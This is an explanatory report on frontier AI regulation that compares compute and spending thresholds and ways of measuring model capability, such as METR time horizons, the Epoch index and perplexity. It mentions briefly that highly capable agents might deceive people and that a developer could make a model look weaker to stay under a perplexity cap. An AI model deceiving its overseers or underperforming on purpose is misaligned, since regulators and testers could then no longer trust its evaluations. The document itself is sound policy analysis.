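The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Compute therefore determines which models could be suspended, but the decision to suspend one would depend on a judgement about risk.

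The bill has not passed and is still being revised. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with a clause that would stop states from imposing new duties of the same kind on AI developers. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let more protective state laws survive, but the full text had not followed by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

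Suppose Model M's developer earned $300 million last year and has spent $2 billion on AI development over the past three years. Model M exceeds every threshold, but its developer's duties vary a good deal.

| Rule | Threshold | Test of company size | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on Model M's developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | In force | Full systemic-risk duties, unless it rebuts the presumption |
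| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | Revoked | None now; formerly had to report to the government |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500m for extra duties | In force | Basic duties only |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500m for extra duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Basic duties only |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending, in two higher tiers | Before Congress | Middle tier: risk plan and yearly audit |

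If the company's revenue grew to $501 million, California would require it to publish a risk plan the following year, although Model M would be as dangerous as before. The revenue test is meant to protect small firms, but a firm that can afford Model M is not small in the ordinary sense. In practice, the test mostly helps young laboratories that have raised a lot of money from investors but don't yet sell much. The FRONTIER Act's lower revenue figure and its spending test would bring many of them into the middle tier.

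Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), measures compute in dollars. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Model M would meet the cost test at any price above $1 per chip-hour. If cloud prices fell below that, an identical model would be exempt, so the threshold in FLOP would rise each time computing got cheaper. The revenue test could cause problems sooner, because a newly trained system has no earnings from the previous year. Unless regulators treated it as a new version of an existing product, it would be exempt when people knew least about it.

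### Where to put the threshold and when to move it

There is no scientific reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 in particular. Erben and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on how many models a regulator can examine properly, and they would aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced. They recommended that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 because 10^25 covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

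Counts of models above a given threshold are estimates, since most leading developers don't publish their training compute. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, which was more than Erben and colleagues wanted the regulator to examine. Far fewer had passed 10^26 FLOP, though Epoch estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released that February, had used several times that amount. Both counts are almost certainly too low now, given how fast the largest training runs have been growing.

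Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold over time, but there are also reasons to raise it. Regulators have limited staff, more ordinary companies can afford a given amount of compute as chips improve, and society may adapt to abilities that once seemed alarming. Which way the threshold should move depends on its purpose. A regulator who wants early warning of new abilities needs to see only the largest models and can raise the threshold as those models grow, but one who wants to examine every model above a fixed level of ability would have to keep lowering it.

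Erben and colleagues suggest updating the threshold either through a review twice a year or by an automatic rule, such as setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. If Model M were the largest today, the automatic threshold would be 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP. With runs growing fivefold a year, the threshold would exceed Model M's training compute in about 17 months. The rule would then no longer cover Model M, even if nobody had addressed whatever made it risky.

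American legislators have been more cautious about changing the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check. It can only make recommendations, so any change needs a new law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let an official change the threshold by regulation, but only upwards. The official would have to consider improvements in algorithms, but could not lower the threshold even if those improvements justified it. This looks like a mistake in a bill meant to cover the models that pose catastrophic risk.

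### Checking a reported figure

A regulator can start by asking for both estimates, as Erben and colleagues recommend. Suppose Model M's developer wants to stay under 10^26 FLOP and reports 9.9 × 10^25. If it admits to running 100,000 chips for 1,000 hours, it has to claim utilisation of 27.5% instead of the actual 40%, and about 41 trillion training tokens instead of the actual 60 trillion. Having to make both claims makes a false report harder to construct, but both are believable. Comparing the estimates is therefore better at catching careless reporting than carefully prepared false reports.

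A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and it could estimate the size of a training run from data on the customer's workloads, without seeing the model or its training text. This is why Heim and Koessler claim that outsiders can verify training compute. The claim is true in principle, but Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators the legal authority to obtain this data, and they expect cloud companies to resist sharing it, to protect their customers' confidentiality. If a developer trains in its own data centres, no cloud company holds these records. Even complete records of chip use would leave room for dispute over how much of the time went on training Model M and how much on serving users or running experiments.

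Finding a run that nobody declared is harder still. Governments could make cloud companies identify their largest customers, much as banks have to, or keep a register of big computing clusters and their owners. Executive Order 14110 included a version of the register, a duty to report clusters above a certain capacity. A register would narrow the search to the few companies able to train a model like M, but it wouldn't show what they are doing with the chips.

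Regulators can also investigate when a model does much better on tests than its reported compute would predict. A more efficient training method would produce the same discrepancy, so it doesn't justify a penalty. Erben and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, because employees know whether the developer underreported its compute.

They think thorough verification is probably not feasible without new legal powers or international agreements. That may be tolerable if a compute threshold only triggers some tests and paperwork, since a company that hides a training run escapes only those requirements and risks a scandal if an employee talks. Enforcing a limit on compute would require far better checks than any regulator now has.

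## Why training compute misses some dangerous models, and the proposed repairs

An accurate compute figure doesn't help a regulator if the dangerous model is below the threshold. The best-known argument that this would happen is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly.

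Much of the evidence came from small models that outperformed large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B, despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look because parameter count is only one part of training compute. The small models were also newer, so their advantage partly reflects better training methods.

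The best language models are no longer reliably those trained with the most compute. Defenders of thresholds had a good argument in 2024, when the news site Transformer published *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* conceded that small models sometimes beat larger ones but said that the best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. But OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. They included models that advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*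 (2026).

Some of the world's most capable models therefore appear to fall outside the definition of a frontier model in California, New York and the main bill in Congress. Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer because of a larger model, but California apparently wouldn't require it to publish reports on its smaller models. Europe's lower threshold may well cover them.

### How dangerous models stay under the threshold

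If better algorithms and cleaner data cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 / 3³, or about 3.7 × 10^24, in three years. Because the reduction compounds, the result depends heavily on the yearly rate. The table below starts from a run of 10^26 FLOP, which costs about $140 million on the assumptions used for Model M, and holds chip prices constant.

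| Yearly reduction in compute needed | FLOP needed after three years | Cost after three years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.25 × 10^25 | $17 million | 40 months |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^24 | $5 million | 25 months |
| 10× | 10^23 | $140,000 | 12 months |
| 50× | 8 × 10^20 | $1,100 | 7 months |

The true rate could be anywhere in that range. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho gives a best guess of about 10× a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2× and 50×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found 2–6×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure by averaging over several levels of capability, using subjective weights. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the rate directly from individual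 models and got values from 2× to 400×, with a median of around 10×, but describes that method as quite unreliable. The rate is hard to measure because developers often don't publish their training compute, and most tests become too easy for models before anyone can plot a long trend.

Ho's guess also predates most of 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since February than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI credits investment in compute as well as research, so efficiency did not necessarily improve seven times faster. But the calculation gives no reason to think progress has slowed.

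Running a model is different from training it, and a legislator who used the price of running models to update a training threshold could lower the threshold too fast. Prices fall partly because chips get cheaper and sellers compete. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a study by Gundlach and colleagues that tried to remove both effects and estimated an efficiency gain of around 3× a year.

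Small developers may benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more as compute increases. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, small dangerous models will arrive later than the table implies. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates to 10^23, which Ho calls heroic. Ho also gives much of the credit to better data, and it isn't clear that better data helps large models more than small ones.

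In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities while using 3% of the compute. The compute that trained the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total, so a company could keep a teacher above 10^25 FLOP and sell a nearly equal student below it. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the law firm Fenwick doubts that this would work in Europe, where the authorities can also classify a model by its benchmark results, a power California's regulator lacks. Competitors, including Chinese ones, can also distil a model they only pay to use. But because a student needs a teacher, testing the teacher would give a regulator some warning of what students might soon be able to do.

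Existing thresholds don't count the compute a model uses for inference after release, which can make up for a smaller training run. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and it did better the longer it reasoned. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to the smaller o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. The later o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss as the older GPT-4o, but it scored 149 on an index of overall capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

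Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and extra inference can replace training only up to a point. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a model at GPT-4's level might not be able to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute well. Users also pay for the extra inference every time, whereas a developer pays for training once.

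Compute thresholds can miss dangerous narrow models because the danger of these models comes mainly from their data. For this reason, President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold (Cohere, *The Limits of Thresholds*, 2024). California copied only the higher number. Even the lower threshold doesn't distinguish between sequences from harmless plants and those from dangerous viruses. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that two models can be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a developer might keep hazardous biological data out of its most capable agent but also own a much weaker model trained on that data.

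Spreading a training run over many sites makes it harder to find, although the law would still cover the model because the total compute isn't reduced. If data centres must identify only customers who rent enough chips to train a covered model, a developer can avoid being identified by renting fewer chips from each of several data centres, as Ball explained in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 issue of the newsletter Hyperdimensional. The sites would have to keep billions of changing weights synchronised over long distances, and Ball was unsure how far anyone could take this approach. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) used a simulation and found that the extra cost would not be much of a barrier.

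Transformer considered the worry misplaced, because a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it and would probably get caught. That argument is convincing for a $140 million training run, but less so if three years of better algorithms reduce the cost to $5 million or $140,000.

### Changing the number or what it counts

The simplest repair is to change the threshold, but neither lowering nor raising it solves the problem. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that regulators must lower the threshold once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below it. It also predicts that this will eventually stop working, for example if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model. Lowering the threshold also means examining more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models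 would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. A regulator who lowered the threshold at the threefold rate to 3.7 × 10^24 would have to examine even more than 165, but Erben and colleagues recommend examining 10 to 20. Raising the threshold would miss even more of the small, efficient models that cause the problem.

Another option is to define the frontier relative to other models. Hooker would set the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year, so that it adjusts automatically. She would also use an index of several measures instead of compute alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. That definition would include a top Claude model regardless of its training compute.

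A relative definition doesn't go out of date, but it measures a model's rank, and a model doesn't become safer when a better one appears. If last year's best model could help someone make a pathogen, a new model that matches it just over a year later is about as dangerous but falls outside the one-year definition. A percentile threshold also covers more models when people release more. The top 5% of 200 models is 10, and the top 5% of 1,000 is 50, even if the additional 800 are all trivial. Developers would also have trouble planning, because their duties would depend on what their competitors released.

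Counting inference compute would address the weakness that o1 exposed, but it's hard to decide what to count. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. Working through 10 million tokens on one hard problem would use 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which costs about $3 at Model M's rates and is 50 million times less than 10^26. A threshold low enough to cover that would also cover many ordinary programmers. Adding up all of a model's use would mostly measure its popularity. A chatbot on the same model that gave a billion 1,000-token answers a day would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 500 days, even if every answer were harmless.

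Ord points out that such a threshold would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. He tentatively suggests keeping the threshold of 10^26 FLOP of pretraining and adding a smaller one. This is more practical if the smaller threshold applies to models built for heavy inference, because a regulator could identify those models before release.

Monitoring inference directly is partly feasible. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or control it and found that commercial technology already exists for fifteen. But none was adequate against a state running its own models. The ratings also assume that a major commercial provider runs the model, so they don't cover anyone using open weights on their own hardware. Checking individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy far more than checking a training run does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds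 that monitors can currently distinguish training from inference by their patterns of computation, but may lose that ability as the two become more alike.

### Using compute only as a first filter

Transformer, like Koessler and colleagues, would use compute only to decide which models to test, and would restrict a model only if the test results justified it. Testing every new model would burden start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations on models that obviously pose no danger.

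Whether the filter is worth having depends on how many models there are and how many dangerous ones it misses. In the invented example with 50 models, 4 of them dangerous, the high trigger missed one and cost $540 million in total, while testing all 50 would have cost $250 million. With 5,000 models and the same 4 dangerous ones, testing everything would cost $25 billion, and a filter that missed all 4 would still be cheaper. The real number of models is very large if it includes every small variant published online, so some filter seems unavoidable. But that doesn't justify a filter set at 10^26 FLOP if several of the best models fall below it.

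*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute and cost thresholds most firmly for purely procedural duties, such as registering a model with the government, because a mistake then results only in unnecessary paperwork. Even for stricter rules, the paper says compute and cost may be the only usable proxies until governments can evaluate models well themselves. The paperwork argument is weaker when a threshold misses a dangerous model.

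Versions of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, tried to fix this by covering both models above a certain amount of compute or cost and models with similar capabilities. Transformer calls the capability clause "a bit of a fudge" but supports it. The clause would cover a distilled or efficient model, but a developer below the compute threshold would have to test its model to learn whether the law's testing requirement applied.

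### Regulating the company

A regulator could avoid much of this by looking at who trains the models. Dean Ball, who joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper, and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale University propose that the main trigger for regulation be a characteristic of the developer. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties apply to the company's risky activities as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose between the possible duties, which range from publishing information to constant inspection like that of nuclear plants.

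One argument for a threshold based on research spending is that frontier developers and their budgets change more slowly than training methods do. By Ball and Ramakrishnan's count, only five to ten American firms develop frontier systems. A legislator with no technical background can also understand a research budget more easily than the difference between pretraining and reinforcement learning. A high spending threshold spares start-ups, and unlike rules triggered by dangerous abilities, it doesn't give developers a reason to avoid looking for those abilities.

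Some dangers also have little to do with any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such failures. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking, where a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulating one product at a time makes more sense for medicines, because what a manufacturer does after a medicine leaves the factory rarely makes it more dangerous.

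Regulating the company also reduces arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their systems, so a law that requires a report for each new model has to define which changes are big enough to count. Under company-based regulation, a developer would regularly report any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. It would also report any major decision likely to increase capability substantially, even if the result wasn't called a new model.

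Ball later drafted a federal bill along these lines, published as Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. Research spending would trigger a duty to disclose how a company handles frontier risks, and a large number of monthly users would trigger a separate duty to publish how its models are meant to behave. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that spends heavily and plans no product until it reaches superintelligence, would have only the first duty, whereas a rule based on revenue or users would miss it. Character.AI, whose companion chatbots are popular but probably cheap to develop, would only have to publish how its models are meant to behave.

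One objection is that companies would evade the rule by dividing research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this, such as the tests of common control in banking law, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few firms. That seems right about subsidiaries, but the definition of research spending looks easier to exploit. The sample text covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broadly capable models, and a company near the threshold could argue that some of its engineers and chips were only serving customers.

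The size of the spending threshold also matters. Model M's developer spent $2 billion on AI over three years. If it spent evenly, that is about $670 million a year, so the sample trigger would not cover it even though it had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. The FRONTIER Act's test of $1 billion over 36 months would cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider hybrid triggers, including one that would impose company-wide duties on any developer that has trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP. This would cover Model M's developer, and would still do so when its next model was smaller and better. It would not cover a developer that had reached the frontier without crossing the compute threshold, unless the law also covered high spending.

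Ball and Ramakrishnan are more concerned that a spending threshold would miss cheap but dangerous models. If the compute needed for a given ability fell tenfold a year, a training run that cost $140 million would cost $140,000 three years later, and no threshold that exempted start-ups could cover everyone able to afford it. They answer that the largest developers would still create risks of their own, such as sophisticated deception by the most capable agents, and that society would still need to learn about those risks early.

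For dangerous models behind the frontier, they admit they have no very good answer. If only a manageable number of firms could build such models, a separate company-based rule might cover those firms, but they doubt the number would stay that small. Strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They most confidently support massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure from attack. They expect the defenders to need frontier models, so governments would still have to decide how to regulate the companies that make them.

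## Measuring what a model can do

After a regulator selects models by compute or companies by spending, someone has to find out what the models can do. Testers rely mainly on four kinds of measurement: tests for a specific dangerous ability, experiments on how much a model helps people, scores that combine many tests, and the length of task a model can complete. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed perplexity as a fifth.

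### Tests for a dangerous ability

Testers choose a way a model could cause harm and turn its steps into tasks. For computer attacks, they might build a simulated company network and see how far the model gets into it. For biology, they might ask questions that normally take laboratory experience to answer and compare the model's answers with specialists' answers. The developer then checks the results against its capability threshold.

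OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes such tests for an open-weight release. The company tracks biological and chemical ability, cyber ability, and AI self-improvement, and sets a threshold it calls "High" for each. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, fell below all three thresholds. Because an attacker could download the weights and train the model further, OpenAI also fine-tuned and tested one version for biology and another for cyberattacks. Its safety advisory group concluded that both were still below High. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to matching the fine-tuned version, so the release would give attackers little they didn't already have.

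Success shows that a model can break into the simulated network, but failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers used the wrong prompts or tools. Success on the biology tests doesn't show that a model can help a novice make something in a laboratory, because answering expert questions is a different task.

### Studies of how much a model helps people

An uplift study directly measures how much a model helps people do a dangerous task. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task, usually a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one. One group can use the model and the other has only the internet. The difference in their success rates is the uplift. METR helped run a biology trial of this kind and published lessons from it in February 2026.

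These trials need a lot of people. Suppose 5 of 50 volunteers succeed without the model and 10 of 50 succeed with it. The success rate doubles from 10% to 20%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points, so the trial can't rule out that the model made no difference. With 200 volunteers in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 3 to 17 points. Finding 400 people and supervising them in a laboratory could take months, by which time the developer may have released a better model. Regulators could more realistically run a few large trials to learn which scores on cheaper tests correlate with real uplift.

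### Combined scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. It assumes that each model has a single level of ability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer searches for the model abilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 140 would score 50%, one at 150 would score 73%, one at 160 would score 88% and one at 170 would score 95%. Epoch can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests.

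The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. Models that don't reason before answering have improved by only 6 points a year. Individual scores are less certain than the trend. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval spans about half a year of progress at the frontier.

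The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. When Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress, it found one on several measures but not on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers hadn't focused on training models to work under such constraints. A combined score may therefore partly reflect what developers chose to train for. It would also give a low rank to a small model that was good at designing pathogens and bad at everything else.

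### METR's time horizon

METR measures ability in a unit that is easier to interpret, the time people take to do a task. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to those times. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

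Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of each of four lengths.

| Time the task takes a person | Tasks the model completes | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 of 10 | 81% |
| 1 hour | 7 of 10 | 68% |
| 4 hours | 3 of 10 | 32% |
| 8 hours | 2 of 10 | 19% |

The curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the task length, *h* is the time horizon and *k* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The best fit is *h* = 2 hours and *k* = 1.06. The suite has no two-hour tasks, but the curve implies that the model would complete half of them. The same curve crosses 80% at about 32 minutes, so someone who needs a more reliable worker should look at a much shorter horizon. Both figures refer to how long a person would take, which may be very different from how long the model takes.

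*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the original ChatGPT model, GPT-3.5, had a horizon of about 30 seconds and that GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. METR (2026) calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. It got the same figure with a new set of tasks, but the two results aren't fully independent because it reused the old estimates for the earliest models. Growth has been faster in recent years. Epoch AI found that growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

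The human completion times are a weak point. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calculates that METR's original estimates used only about three successful human attempts per task, mostly by people from its employees' professional network. METR paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness, though it also paid bonuses for speed. Models may also have memorised some solutions, since about a third of the task families Witkin checked had public ones.

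Some of these errors would affect the level of the time horizon more than its growth. If every estimate of how long humans take were double the true time, a measured horizon of 12 hours would really be 6 hours, but the doubling time would stay the same. This is reassuring for forecasters, but a rule that took effect at 12 hours would depend on the level.

The tasks also may not represent real work well, since most are self-contained and have answers a computer can check. In METR's original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Newer models are far more capable, but METR found in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic checks. METR's November update added tasks that need judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation. Its staff judged none of the models'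 designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

Data from inside AI companies show a larger gap. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Part of the difference comes from whose work was timed, because an expert in a particular field can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR hires. Even if that accounted for a factor of ten, the benchmark horizons would still be three to four times too long.

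### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Log-perplexity is the same thing as the pretraining loss that earlier sections mentioned. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, its log-perplexity is 1.07 and its perplexity is 2.9. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

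OpenAI measured its models' log-perplexity on part of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. The figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has fallen below 0.8 for recent models. OpenAI associates these small differences with large differences in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps, and a model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

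Cotra and Denain calculated the sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one. The newer rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the sudden fall could be two years of ordinary research and unused computing power taking effect at once. This is broadly consistent with OpenAI's own explanation.

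Unlike some other tests, perplexity changes gradually, so it doesn't become useless when models start getting every answer right, and measuring it takes no skill in prompting. But it covers only pretraining. The newsletter thezvi points out that OpenAI's figures barely moved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours.

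Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same objection when he published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives some of his figures. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, while the later o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A limit on loss set between those two values would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

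Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much models progress without improving in perplexity. He predicted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models from their log-perplexity and release date. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. So about half of the progress (52%, 95% interval 35% to 75%) happened without any improvement in perplexity. If the best closed models behave similarly, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress by less, since developers under a cap would have more reason to improve post-training.

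Log-perplexity is difficult to compare across companies because their tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, work differently. Suppose a model's total loss on a 4,000-byte passage is 900. If its tokenizer makes 1,000 tokens, log-perplexity is 0.90. If another tokenizer makes 800 tokens and the total loss is the same, log-perplexity is 1.125, although the model predicts the passage equally well. Converting the loss to bits and dividing by the number of bytes gives 0.32 bits per byte in both cases. Microsoft's head of AI has suggested that companies may need to report this figure. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 model directly with OpenAI's, at 0.819, because it uses the same tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the same test text.

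The choice of text could also distort the results. OpenAI's text is code, and recent models train more heavily on code, so their scores might exaggerate their general improvement. But Ivanov's main result was about the same for code, web pages and a mixture of other text. All of his text was newer than the models' training data, and a regulator could also use newer text to make sure that no model has seen the test before.

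Deliberate manipulation would be harder to prevent. Ivanov gives the intentionally silly example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, however capable it was. A company trying to stay above a minimum perplexity could look for subtler ways to make its model seem worse.

### When tests become too easy

Most tests have a ceiling. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering subjects from history to computer science, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. The best models are now so close to that figure that differences between them may be noise. Lee says AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

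METR's measure has a different flaw, which is that its error bars widen as models approach the ceiling. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence of where its success rate would fall below half. The equivalent in the invented example would be completing nine of the ten eight-hour tasks. One of METR's researchers told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. A single task could therefore have decided whether a law with a 10-hour threshold applied.

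The usual remedy is to write harder tests, which works for a while. METR introduced an enlarged suite in January 2026, weeks before Opus 4.6 came out, and needed much longer tasks by November. At $50 an hour or more, a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000 for one programmer and $24,000 for three. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would agree to do one. METR estimated the length of some tasks in its November suite, which saves money but makes it less certain how long they take humans.

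METR has also tried a measure without a pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which a person and an AI system would achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value below that budget and the person above it. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 of human work. Six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure can distinguish between models that would both pass or both fail an ordinary test, but the estimated cost of human work is very uncertain and comes from a single project.

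### Weak elicitation

A test can also underestimate a model if the testers don't elicit its best performance. According to its model card, gpt-oss-120b scored 56% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, at low reasoning effort and 96% at high effort. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder academic test, it scored 5% at low effort without tools and 19% at high effort with them. The weights were the same each time, so a regulator who saw only the low-effort results would badly underestimate the model.

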